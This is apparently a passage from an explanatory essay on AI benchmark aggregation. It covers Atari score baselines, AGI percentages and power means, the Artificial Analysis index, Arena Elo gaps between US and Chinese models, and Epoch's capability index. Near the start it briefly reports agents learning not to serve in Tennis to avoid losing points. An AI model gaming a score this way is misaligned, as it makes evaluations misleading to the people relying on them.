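Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of its time, had a median score of about 200% and a mean of about 800% relative to the human tester. Toromanoff and colleagues rescaled the same published scores so that the world record was 100%, and got a median of 4.2% and a mean of 24.1%. Rainbow beat the record in two games. When they retrained it under stricter rules, which among other things made the games less predictable, its median fell to 2.6% and it beat the record in one.

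The record is not obviously the fairer baseline. Agarwal and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because agents play for 30 minutes, whereas record holders may have played for many hours. This matters a lot in games where a good player never dies, because the score grows with the time allowed. Toromanoff and colleagues had the same worry and let the agents play for up to 100 hours. Rainbow's median rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%, and its mean from 17% to 25%, with three games above the record. Extra time therefore explains little of the gap, at least for Rainbow.

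Even against the tester, a "superhuman" score can mean very little. Toromanoff and colleagues noted that some agents learn not to serve in Tennis, because they would lose points by playing badly. MuZero scored exactly 0 in Tennis, as such an agent would. The tester scored −8.3, so MuZero's result counts as 153% of human level.

*Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020) compares DreamerV2 with older agents under both baselines. It recommends capping each game's score at the world record before averaging, so that no game can count for more than 100%.

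| How the 55 games are combined | Rainbow | IQN | DreamerV2 | DreamerV2 over Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median, tester = 1 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 2.15 | 1.5 times |
| Mean, tester = 1 | 9.12 | 8.85 | 11.33 | 1.2 times |
| Mean, record = 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 2.6 times |
| Mean, record = 1, each game capped at 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 1.6 times |

Rainbow scores higher than IQN when measured against the tester, but lower when measured against the record. DreamerV2 beats both under all four methods, but by a factor that ranges from 1.2 to 2.6. The mean against the tester is also very sensitive to details of the agent. Removing layer normalisation, a standard component, from an earlier version of DreamerV2 cut that mean from 11.33 to 5.95, while the median barely changed, from 1.64 to 1.66.

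Agents kept improving. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports a mean of 3,381% against the tester for a later Dreamer, and 74% against the records, or 38% with the cap. The cap lowers the mean because the agent is far above the record in some games. In Assault, for example, the record is 8,647 points and Dreamer scored 26,010. The same year, *Learnable Behavior Control* (2023) announced in its title that it was breaking human world records. But *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still uses the old baseline, converting its results with the random and human scores from the DQN work.

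### The same average in 2026

*1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses a formula similar to the Atari one. It gave AI coding agents seven machine learning tasks, each with a simple working training program. The agents had 40 to 120 minutes per task, on one graphics processor, to train a better model. The aggregate score is the mean relative improvement, (agent − baseline) / baseline, with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest of the seven agents, at 0.302, or 30%.

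| Task | Baseline | Opus 4.7 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling (lower is better) | 3.438 | 2.086 | 39% |
| Image classification | 0.343 | 0.690 | 101% |
| Image segmentation | 0.660 | 0.807 | 22% |
| Predicting properties of molecules | 0.706 | 0.775 | 10% |
| Classifying forest types from a table | 0.806 | 0.970 | 20% |
| Time-series forecasting (lower is better) | 0.384 | 0.376 | 2% |
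| Text classification | 0.793 | 0.921 | 16% |

Image classification accounts for 48% of the total because its baseline is weak. The baseline program given to the agents classifies 34% of images correctly, while Kampa and colleagues cite a published result of 63% on the same data. With 63% as the baseline, Opus 4.7's improvement on that task would fall from 101% to 10%, and its aggregate would be 17%. The median improvement is 20%. Using the median moves Kimi K2.6, an open model, from fifth place to last, although the bottom three are then within half a percentage point of each other.

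So the benchmark has the Atari problem too, but in a milder form. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, which limits the improvement on image classification to 192%. Time Pilot had no comparable limit and reached 28,487%.

The new formula also lacks one of the old one's better features, which was to subtract the score of random guessing. On the molecule task, guessing scores 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both scores raises Opus 4.7's gain over the baseline from 10% to 34%.

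The direction of scoring also affects the results. If the five tasks where higher is better were scored by their distance from a perfect result, the aggregate would be 44%, and GPT-5.5 would overtake Claude Sonnet 4.6 for second place. Opus 4.7 stays first under all of these changes, though it leads the published ranking by less than one percentage point.

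## Scores out of 100: the AGI percentage and the Artificial Analysis index

Average Atari scores could reach thousands of percent because a single game could add almost any amount to the average. Most aggregates in today's headlines are scores out of 100, so no test can dominate the rest in that way. Whoever builds the aggregate still has to decide how much each test counts and whether a high score on one can make up for failure on another.

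### Ten abilities, ten points each

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI as versatile as a person, but people disagree about what would qualify. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose defining it as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Ten broad abilities are worth 10 points each, and a score of 100 means AGI.

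| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5's total is 2.1 times GPT-4's, but that doesn't mean GPT-5 is twice as capable or twice as close to AGI. Ten of the 30 extra points come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored nothing because it could not process images or sound. GPT-5 has 1.6 times GPT-4's points on general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and 3.1 times as many on the other seven abilities. The overall ratio is 2.1 because each ability counts for a tenth of the total, a weighting that Hendrycks and colleagues chose to reward breadth.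 They accept that other weights could be reasonable.

The points also involve judgement. The paper describes tasks but has no fixed set of questions, so people who grade the same model by hand can arrive at slightly different totals. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5 scored 58%.

### What adding the points assumes

The total gives a point in every ability the same weight, so strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues note that a model could score 90% without being able to store any new long-term memories, a kind of amnesia that would severely limit it. They warn that the total "could be misleading" and recommend publishing the ten scores alongside it.

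The assumption makes no difference at 100%, because a model needs full marks in every ability to reach it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) uses this to argue that the models tested in 2025 do not meet the definition of AGI, which requires parity in every ability. Below 100%, the total depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

The *power mean*, also called the generalised mean, turns that question into a number that can be adjusted. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, it is

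M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest score pulls down the result. Suppose one model scores 90, 90 and 10 on three abilities and another scores 60 on all three. For p = 0.5, the square roots of the first model's scores are 9.49, 9.49 and 3.16. Their average is 7.38, and its square is 54.4.

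| Exponent | Scores of 90, 90, 10 | Scores of 60, 60, 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (arithmetic mean) | 63.3 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 54.4 | 60 |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 43.3 | 60 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 24.5 | 60 |
| Towards minus infinity (the lowest score) | 10 | 60 |

The uneven model wins only under the most forgiving of these rules.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the power mean to the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using the earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. To avoid picking one exponent p, he proposed averaging the results over every value of p from −1 to 1.

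| Exponent | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5's multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 58% | 2.1 |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0% | 16% | about 66 before rounding |
| −1 | 0% | 0% | undefined after rounding |
| Average over −1 to 1 | 7% | 24% | 3.4 |

GPT-5 looks further from AGI under the stricter rules, but its lead over GPT-4 looks larger. GPT-4 scores zero on four abilities and GPT-5 on only one, so the stricter rules penalize GPT-4 more.

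The 16% depends on a further assumption. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, the problem that ruled it out for Atari, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. Nothing about either model determines which replacement is right. If the replacement were 1% of full marks, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 39% and its multiplier 4.2. If it were a billionth, the mean would be 8% and the multiplier more than 500.

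Fourati argues that strict rules suit intelligence because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. He also notes that his 24% for GPT-5 is close to the 10% to 18% that versions of the model scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles, and that his 7% for GPT-4 is close to its 6% on another hard test. This is weak support, because his appendix lists 17 benchmark scores for GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model, and they range from 1% to 94%, so almost any total would be close to one of them.

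Hendrycks and colleagues also think that the weakest parts limit the whole, and compare an artificial mind to an engine with defective components. But their paper also describes how strengths make up for weaknesses in practice. People who use a model without long-term memory often paste entire collections of documents into its prompt, which works for a while but is expensive and fails on jobs that take weeks. The right exponent therefore depends on the job. Long-term memory hardly matters for answering one question about a contract, but it matters a great deal for working as someone's assistant for a year.

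The choice also changes which improvements look important. If GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 30% of full marks, its total would rise only from 57% to 60%, but its geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%.

Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic mean can also change the order of models. On the 17 benchmarks in Fourati's appendix, GPT-5.1 has an arithmetic mean of 58.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 56.5. Their geometric means are 39.7 and 42.3, which puts Sonnet 4.5 ahead. The largest cause is a test of understanding computer screens, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2%.

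### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis produces the index and updates it as models improve. Developers and journalists use it as a quick ranking of new models. Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 on October 27, with four equally weighted categories.

| Category | Test and weight | What the model has to do |
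|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, 15% | Complete tasks from long business projects |
| | AutomationBench-AA, 5% | Carry out routine work across several office programs |
| | GDP.pdf, 5% | Answer questions about long professional documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, 15% | Write changes that a software project would accept |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0, 10% | Complete tasks by typing commands |
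| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, 15% | Carry out scientific research tasks on a computer |
| | CritPt v2, 10% | Solve 40 hard physics problems |
| General | AA-Omniscience, 15% | Answer factual questions (10%) without making things up (5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond, 10% | Answer 1,000 difficult academic questions |

The index lets a model's strengths on some tests make up for its weaknesses on others. A zero on CritPt, for example, lowers a model's index score by at most 10 points. Some of the tests score individual tasks much more strictly. GDP.pdf gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, and AutomationBench-AA gives a task zero if the model breaks any of its safety conditions.

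The total can hide large differences between a model's scores in different areas. Raschka (2026) gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which has a total of 26 but scores 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

Most of the tests produce a percentage, but AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating. Elo is the system that ranks chess players by the results of games between them. Here, most of the games are comparisons in which an AI judge decides which of two models did a task better. Elo ratings have no true zero and no maximum, so Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to convert them to percentages. Ratings of 1,000 and 1,500 become 25% and 50%, a ratio of 2. Dividing by 2,500 without subtracting anything would have turned the same judges' verdicts into 40% and 60%, a ratio of 1.5.

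### One model, three scores

Artificial Analysis often replaces tests that have become too easy. In January 2026, version 4.0 of its index dropped three popular tests, and the best score fell from 73 to 50. VentureBeat described this as a deliberate change to leave room for future improvement. In June, Artificial Analysis removed IFBench, a test of following instructions, because it was saturated, and gave more weight to long, practical tasks. In September, it removed the science test GPQA Diamond for the same reason. It removed three more tests in version 5, including a later edition of GDPval-AA, which had carried the largest weight in June.

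The scores below come from Artificial Analysis's announcements and, for versions 3.0 and 4.0, from the news site Aigazine, The Decoder and MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026), all of which copied the company's figures.

| Model | v3.0 (2025) | v4.0 (January) | v4.1 (June) | v4.3 (September) | v5.0 (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | | | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | | | |
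| DeepSeek V4 Pro | | 51.5 | 44 | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | | 57.2 | 46 | | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | | 61.4 | 56 | | |
| Claude Fable 5 | | 64.9 | 60 | 50 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | | | 59 | 47 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | | | | 53 | 57 |

Fable 5 lost 15 points between June and September because of changes to the index. New versions also change the gap between models. Opus 4.8 was 4 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro under version 4.0 and 10 points ahead under 4.1. As a multiplier, its lead went from 1.07 to 1.22 in about a week.

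Such changes can put models back below a score they had passed. In *Four frontier launches in eight days* (July 2026), Artificial Analysis announced that six laboratories had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June. When it introduced version 4.3 two months later, only Anthropic and OpenAI still had a model above 50, although Meta had released a newer model in the meantime.

Even a different grader can change the scores. In August, Artificial Analysis upgraded the AI models that mark some of the answers, which raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely the same.

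Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index alongside version 5 to track models over time on one continuous scale. Raschka records scores from different versions separately, and leaves the new version's score blank if Artificial Analysis has not yet tested a model on it.

The press sometimes treats the index as a quantity of intelligence. The Decoder wrote in a headline that Fable 5 "costs twice as much for 5.7 percent more performance". The cost comparison is sound, because prices have a true zero and Fable 5 was twice as expensive per unit of text. The 5.7% comes from dividing Fable 5's score of 64.9 by Opus 4.8's 61.4 under version 4.0 of the index. A few days later, under version 4.1, the same calculation gave about 7%. One could equally say that Fable 5 missed 9% fewer points than Opus 4.8. The comparison does show buyers that the newer model was only slightly ahead on these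 tests, which may be all the headline was meant to convey.

### When the total is useful

Any single set of weights suits some users better than others, so Artificial Analysis also publishes indices for particular professions. It bases their weights on how often each kind of task comes up in that field. In its finance and accounting index, practical office work counts for 30% and business knowledge for 25%.

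Weights matter even more when a total combines things that people value differently. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested how ten models affect the people who talk to them, using 809 measures from 26 benchmarks. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Equal weights give a total of 60.9%, while tripling the weight on avoiding harm gives 57%. Because the total depends on such choices, the researchers also checked their comparisons between models under other weights and other selections of benchmarks.

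Modest changes of weight are enough to reorder models that are close together. On the 17 benchmarks that Fourati used, GPT-5.1 leads Sonnet 4.5 by 1.7 points when every test counts equally. If the four tests of coding, tool use and understanding screens count double, Sonnet 4.5 leads by 0.2. (Some aggregates avoid fixed weights altogether, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates from the scores how informative each test is.)

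A model with a high rank may also do poorly at ordinary work. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on routine office tasks such as finding files, extracting figures from spreadsheets and querying a database. He wrote 19 task templates and filled each with 30 sets of random values, so that models could not have memorised the answers. Most models attempted the 570 tasks eight times. Roig concluded that traditional benchmark rankings predicted the results poorly, and that newer models in the Llama and Qwen families did not always beat their predecessors. However, he works for Kamiwaza AI, which proposes its own benchmark as the alternative, and all but one of the configurations used models with downloadable weights, many of them small. His result is a good reason to test a cheap model on the actual job before buying it,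 but it is weak evidence of how well an index ranks the most capable models.

Artificial Analysis makes a reasonable case for its index. It runs every model under the same conditions, which isn't guaranteed when developers announce their own results, and publishes the weight it gives each test, so readers who disagree can calculate a different total. The index has also moved towards the kind of office work that Roig found missing from older benchmarks. About 60% of the weight in version 5 goes to tests with private questions or answers. This makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

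A single number also makes surprising results easy to notice. In August the programmer Simon Willison saw that Qwen 3.8 27B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, had the same score as GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model. Willison (2026) called the match "truly astonishing". The two models may still be good at different things, but equal scores are a good reason to look more closely.

Models separated by large gaps also tend to stay in the same order when the tests change. Fable 5, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro ranked in that order under both version 4.0 and version 4.1, although the distances between them changed a lot. Small gaps are less reliable. Gemini 3 Pro was 3 points ahead of Opus 4.5 under version 3.0 and 1 point behind it under version 4.0.

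## The gap between American and Chinese models, as a percentage and in months

The Intelligence Index rescales its one Elo rating before adding it to the other scores, but the best-known comparison of American and Chinese AI takes a percentage of Elo ratings directly. In its 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI reported that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, and that the gap "has effectively closed". The 2.7% is based on ratings from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a rating of 1,503 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464.

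### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Arena types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from one-on-one contests. It gives each competitor a single number, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their numbers:

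chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The 400 is a convention from chess, where a 400-point lead gives odds of ten to one. A computer then searches for the ratings that make the observed votes most likely. Bradley-Terry uses all the votes at once, which suits an AI model that doesn't change, whereas the original Elo system updates a rating after each game because chess players improve and decline.

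The assumption lets Arena rank models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B two times out of three, its odds are 2 to 1 and its lead is about 120 points. If B has the same lead over C, the method predicts that A will beat C at odds of 4 to 1. The prediction can fail if C is good at the things A does badly.

The formula gives 55.6% for a lead of 39 points, so if people compared the two models 100 times and always picked a winner, Opus 4.6 would win about 56 times and Dola-Seed about 44.

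### Why 2.7% has no meaning

Arena's formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding the same constant to every rating would change the percentage gap between two models without changing any prediction.

| Added to every rating | Opus 4.6 | Dola-Seed-2.0 | Lead as a percentage | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,503 | 1,464 | 2.7% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 2,503 | 2,464 | 1.6% | 56% |
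| −1,000 | 503 | 464 | 8.4% | 56% |
| −1,400 | 103 | 64 | 61% | 56% |

No number of votes could show which row is right. This is the Celsius problem again, because Arena ratings form an interval scale.

The percentage also depends on which model's score you divide by. Stanford HAI gives the lead of the best closed model over the best *open-weight* model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. Both figures describe the same 49-point lead, apparently divided by the closed model's score of 1,503 in the first case and the open-weight model's 1,454 in the second.

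The gap between the top American and Chinese models doesn't look large when the ratings are converted into votes, so "effectively closed" is a defensible description of what Arena's voters prefer. Opus 4.6 led OpenAI's best model by 22 points, which corresponds to winning 53% of votes, and Meta's best by 168 points, or 72%. The best Chinese model was much closer to the top than Meta's was. Three years earlier, according to Fortune (2026), the top American model had more than 1,300 points and the top Chinese model fewer than 1,000, so the American model would have won at least about 85% of votes.

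The gap in votes is a weaker measure of what the models can do, because many requests are easy enough for both to answer well. On those requests, the votes split almost evenly even if one model is far better at difficult work.

Other estimates differ from Stanford HAI's. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, a record low, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months (ChinaTechNews, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). But Stanford HAI had put it at 2.7% in March, and in single digits for the whole year before that. In October, the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported a gap of around 3%, also as the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026), so the three figures can't belong to the same series of measurements.

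### Adapting to the voters

A high Arena rating may also partly reflect adaptation to the platform, and Stanford HAI cites *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, as evidence of this. The study found that some large developers had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and could choose which one to publish. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The study also found that a few companies received far more of Arena's data than others, and that training on such data improved results on Arena-style tests.

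Arena disputed the study, saying that any developer could submit models for testing and that one developer submitting more did not make the process unfair to the others.

The statistical problem remains despite that reply. Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions, and chance moves each rating by about 10 points. The highest-rated one will look about 20 points better than it is, which is half of the American lead in March 2026. New votes after the release would correct this error, but not the effect of training on Arena's data.

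The bias may favour American models, so correcting for it might narrow the gap. Meta, Google and OpenAI, which feature most prominently in the study, are American, while most leading Chinese models are open-weight, and open-weight models as a group received a small share of the data.

### How Epoch AI counts months

Measuring the gap in months avoids the problem of the scale's arbitrary zero, because adding a constant to every model's score doesn't change when one model overtook another.

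Epoch AI uses its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to calculate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For every day since 2023, it takes the highest score any Chinese model had reached and finds the last day on which no American model had scored higher. The lag is the time between the two dates. It averages 7 months and has ranged from 4 to 14. The longest lag followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

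This lag grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases a better model, and then it drops suddenly. A single measurement therefore depends on its date.

The lag in months also depends on small differences in score. Epoch AI treats scores within one point as equal. In its data for late 2025, the best Chinese models scored about 145.3 and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scored 146.8. Because o3 was just outside the one-point margin, the lag was measured from April. A margin of 1.5 points would have moved the starting date to June or July and shortened the lag by two or three months. The uncertainty in the scores is much larger than either margin. Epoch AI's interval for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max runs from 139.8 to 153.2, which includes the scores of both o3-mini, from January 2025, and GPT-5.2, from December.

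People also convert a gap in points into months by dividing it by the usual rate of progress, which assumes that progress is steady. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, while models that don't reason at length before answering have improved by 6 points a year. A gap of 8 points is about 7 months at the first rate and 16 at the second. Epoch AI reported that open-weight models in early 2026 had an average gap of 8 points but a lag of only 4 months. The lag was shorter because Epoch AI counted from actual release dates, and the leading models had gained those points faster than the trend.

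These lags describe past progress, so a Chinese developer that is "seven months behind" will match today's best American model in seven months only if it keeps up the same pace.

### Which tests the government uses

The US government's figures come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, lagged by about eight months. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the same model appeared about two months behind.

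CAISI's method is based on item response theory and resembles Arena's, with tasks in place of opponents. The chance of success depends on the difference between a model's ability and a task's difficulty. As on Arena, 400 points mean tenfold odds. CAISI fitted the ratings to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, with equal weight for each of five domains. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. (Expressed as a percentage of the rating, the American lead would be 58%, which is as meaningless as 2.7%.)

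The lag depends mostly on which benchmarks count:

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Science problems | 79% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software bugs | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Visual puzzles | 79% | 46% |
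| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Someone who used only the first five rows would conclude that the gap had nearly closed. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its selection more credible than DeepSeek's. ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench also have non-public questions, so developers could not easily have trained on them. But this doesn't prove that DeepSeek tuned its model to public tests, because several of the tests in the upper rows are close to saturated and could not show a large gap even if one existed.

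In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) evaluated another open-weight Chinese model, released in June. GLM-5.2 had about the same overall capability as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which put it six months behind. In cybersecurity it was similar to Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a gap of four months. The assessment lists benchmarks in four domains and no longer includes the visual puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly, so part of the drop from eight months to six may come from the choice of tests.

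The prompt also affected the scores. CAISI used one that Z.ai recommends for the mathematics tests, and without it the scores were 5% to 10% lower. On those tests, GLM-5.2 and the best American models were within a few points of each other.

The UK's AI Security Institute also tested GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity. The model matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks, which put it four to seven months behind. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025) had earlier estimated a lag of three to six months for Chinese models in general.

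| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded Future, May 2025 | Chinese models in general | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI, January 2026 | Average since 2023 | 7 |
| DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five domains | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 |

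The next major Chinese release, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, produced an even wider spread of results. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models at hacking. On ExploitBench, K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, while the strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. K3's overall cybersecurity rating is much less certain than those of other models because it came from that one benchmark.

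### Which figure appeared in which argument

NIST's 2025 announcement of CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who said that American AI "dominates" and that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". He used the result to argue against relying on foreign AI.

The gap was described both as a percentage and in months on April 16, 2026. Fortune, citing the AI Index, reported that China had nearly closed the performance gap. At a House Select Committee on China hearing that day, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute cited Epoch AI's figure of seven months in his written testimony (Mahmood, 2026). Another witness, Kyle Chan, described a lag of ["several months or more"](Chan).

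The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind since early 2025 because their developers use *distillation*, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Without it, the institute suggests, the American lead "might be far larger than seven months". A steady lag of this length fits that explanation, but it would also fit Chinese developers learning from published research and from what successful products can do. If the institute had started from the 2.7% gap, it would have had to explain why the models were nearly equal instead of why the delay was regular.

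The percentage was more useful for arguments about money. The Next Web (2026) set it beside private investment in AI, which was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Readers could conclude that 23 times the investment had produced a 2.7% advantage. The 23 is a real ratio, but the 2.7% could have been 1.6% or 61%, which would have made the comparison look very different.

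In the debate over chip export controls, the House Select Committee on China listed "lagging model capabilities" among the results of China's weakness in chipmaking and called for the United States to make fuller use of that weakness. A lag supports this argument because it suggests that restricting chips works. If the gap had closed, the argument would have been harder to make, although supporters could still have said that the restrictions were too loose.

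The committee's joint November report with the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) made an argument that depended on Chinese models being good. It warned that American companies were adopting them because they were cheap and competitive with leading American systems. It also argued that the assumption of a safe six-month lag "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Its example was a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, that an American developer had found comparable at building complete exploits to Claude Mythos Preview, which was five months older.

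Five months is only slightly less than six, and CAISI had already measured a four-month gap in cybersecurity in July. The committees were right to limit their claim to particular areas, because CAISI's overall figures that year, six and eight months, did not contradict the six-month assumption. The committees' stronger evidence was that Zhipu had matched Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Anyone can download Zhipu's model and, by the committees' account, remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

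A week later, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A wider gap would help American companies that compete with Chinese ones, but it would do less to address the committees' security concern, because it would delay the release of a dangerous model by only a few more months. In June, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) had argued for judging the risk by what Chinese systems can do, and not only by how far behind they are.

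## The Epoch Capabilities Index

The seven-month lag of Chinese models is the time between points on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index has to cover every leading model since 2023, but few benchmarks have stayed useful for that long, so Epoch AI combines scores from 41 of them. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025. Three Epoch AI researchers wrote the paper with two from Google DeepMind, which funded the study.

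The index's statistics come from item response theory, which educational testers use to compare students who have taken different exams. The index treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark as a single question, with the model's overall score on the benchmark in place of a right or wrong answer.

### From scores to one scale

The formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

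C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. The expected score follows the *logistic function*, an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The expected score flattens out near 100% far above that point and near 0% far below it. The slope determines how quickly the score rises in between.

The formula also works in reverse:

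α × (C − D) = ln(score / (1 − score))

The right-hand side is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so each score gives the distance between a model and a benchmark. With a slope of 1, a model that scores 73% (odds of 2.7 to 1) is 1 unit above the benchmark, and a model that scores 88% is 2 units above it. Models that score 27% and 12% are 1 and 2 units below it.

Here are three imaginary models and three imaginary tests, with four scores missing.

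| | Old test | Middle test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (2022) | 73% | | |
| Model B (2024) | 88% | 27% | |
| Model C (2026) | | 73% | 12% |

Suppose all three slopes are 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scored 73% on it, so A's capability is 1. Model B scored 88%, so B's capability is 2. B scored 27% on the middle test, so that test's difficulty is 3, 1 more than B's capability. Model C scored 73% on the middle test, so C's capability is 4. C scored 12% on the new test, so the new test's difficulty is 6.

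Models A and C have no test in common, and no model took both the old test and the new one, but all six are now on one scale. The formula also predicts the missing scores. A would get 12% on the middle test and less than 1% on the new one, and C would get 98% on the old one.

Model B's two scores connect C, the middle test and the new test to the rest of the scale. Without them, adding 10 to all three positions would leave the fit to the remaining scores unchanged.

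The scale can therefore outlast any one test. By 2026 the old test is useless for ranking new models, but its scores from 2022 and 2024 still fix the positions of A and B. Harder tests can extend the scale upwards as long as some models get informative scores, meaning scores in the middle of the range, on both the harder tests and the easier ones. A score of 98% on the old test would put B at 3.9, and 99% would put it at 4.6, so one percentage point would move B, and everything connected through B, by 0.7 units. Going from 50% to 51% would move them by only 0.04. Epoch AI therefore includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%.

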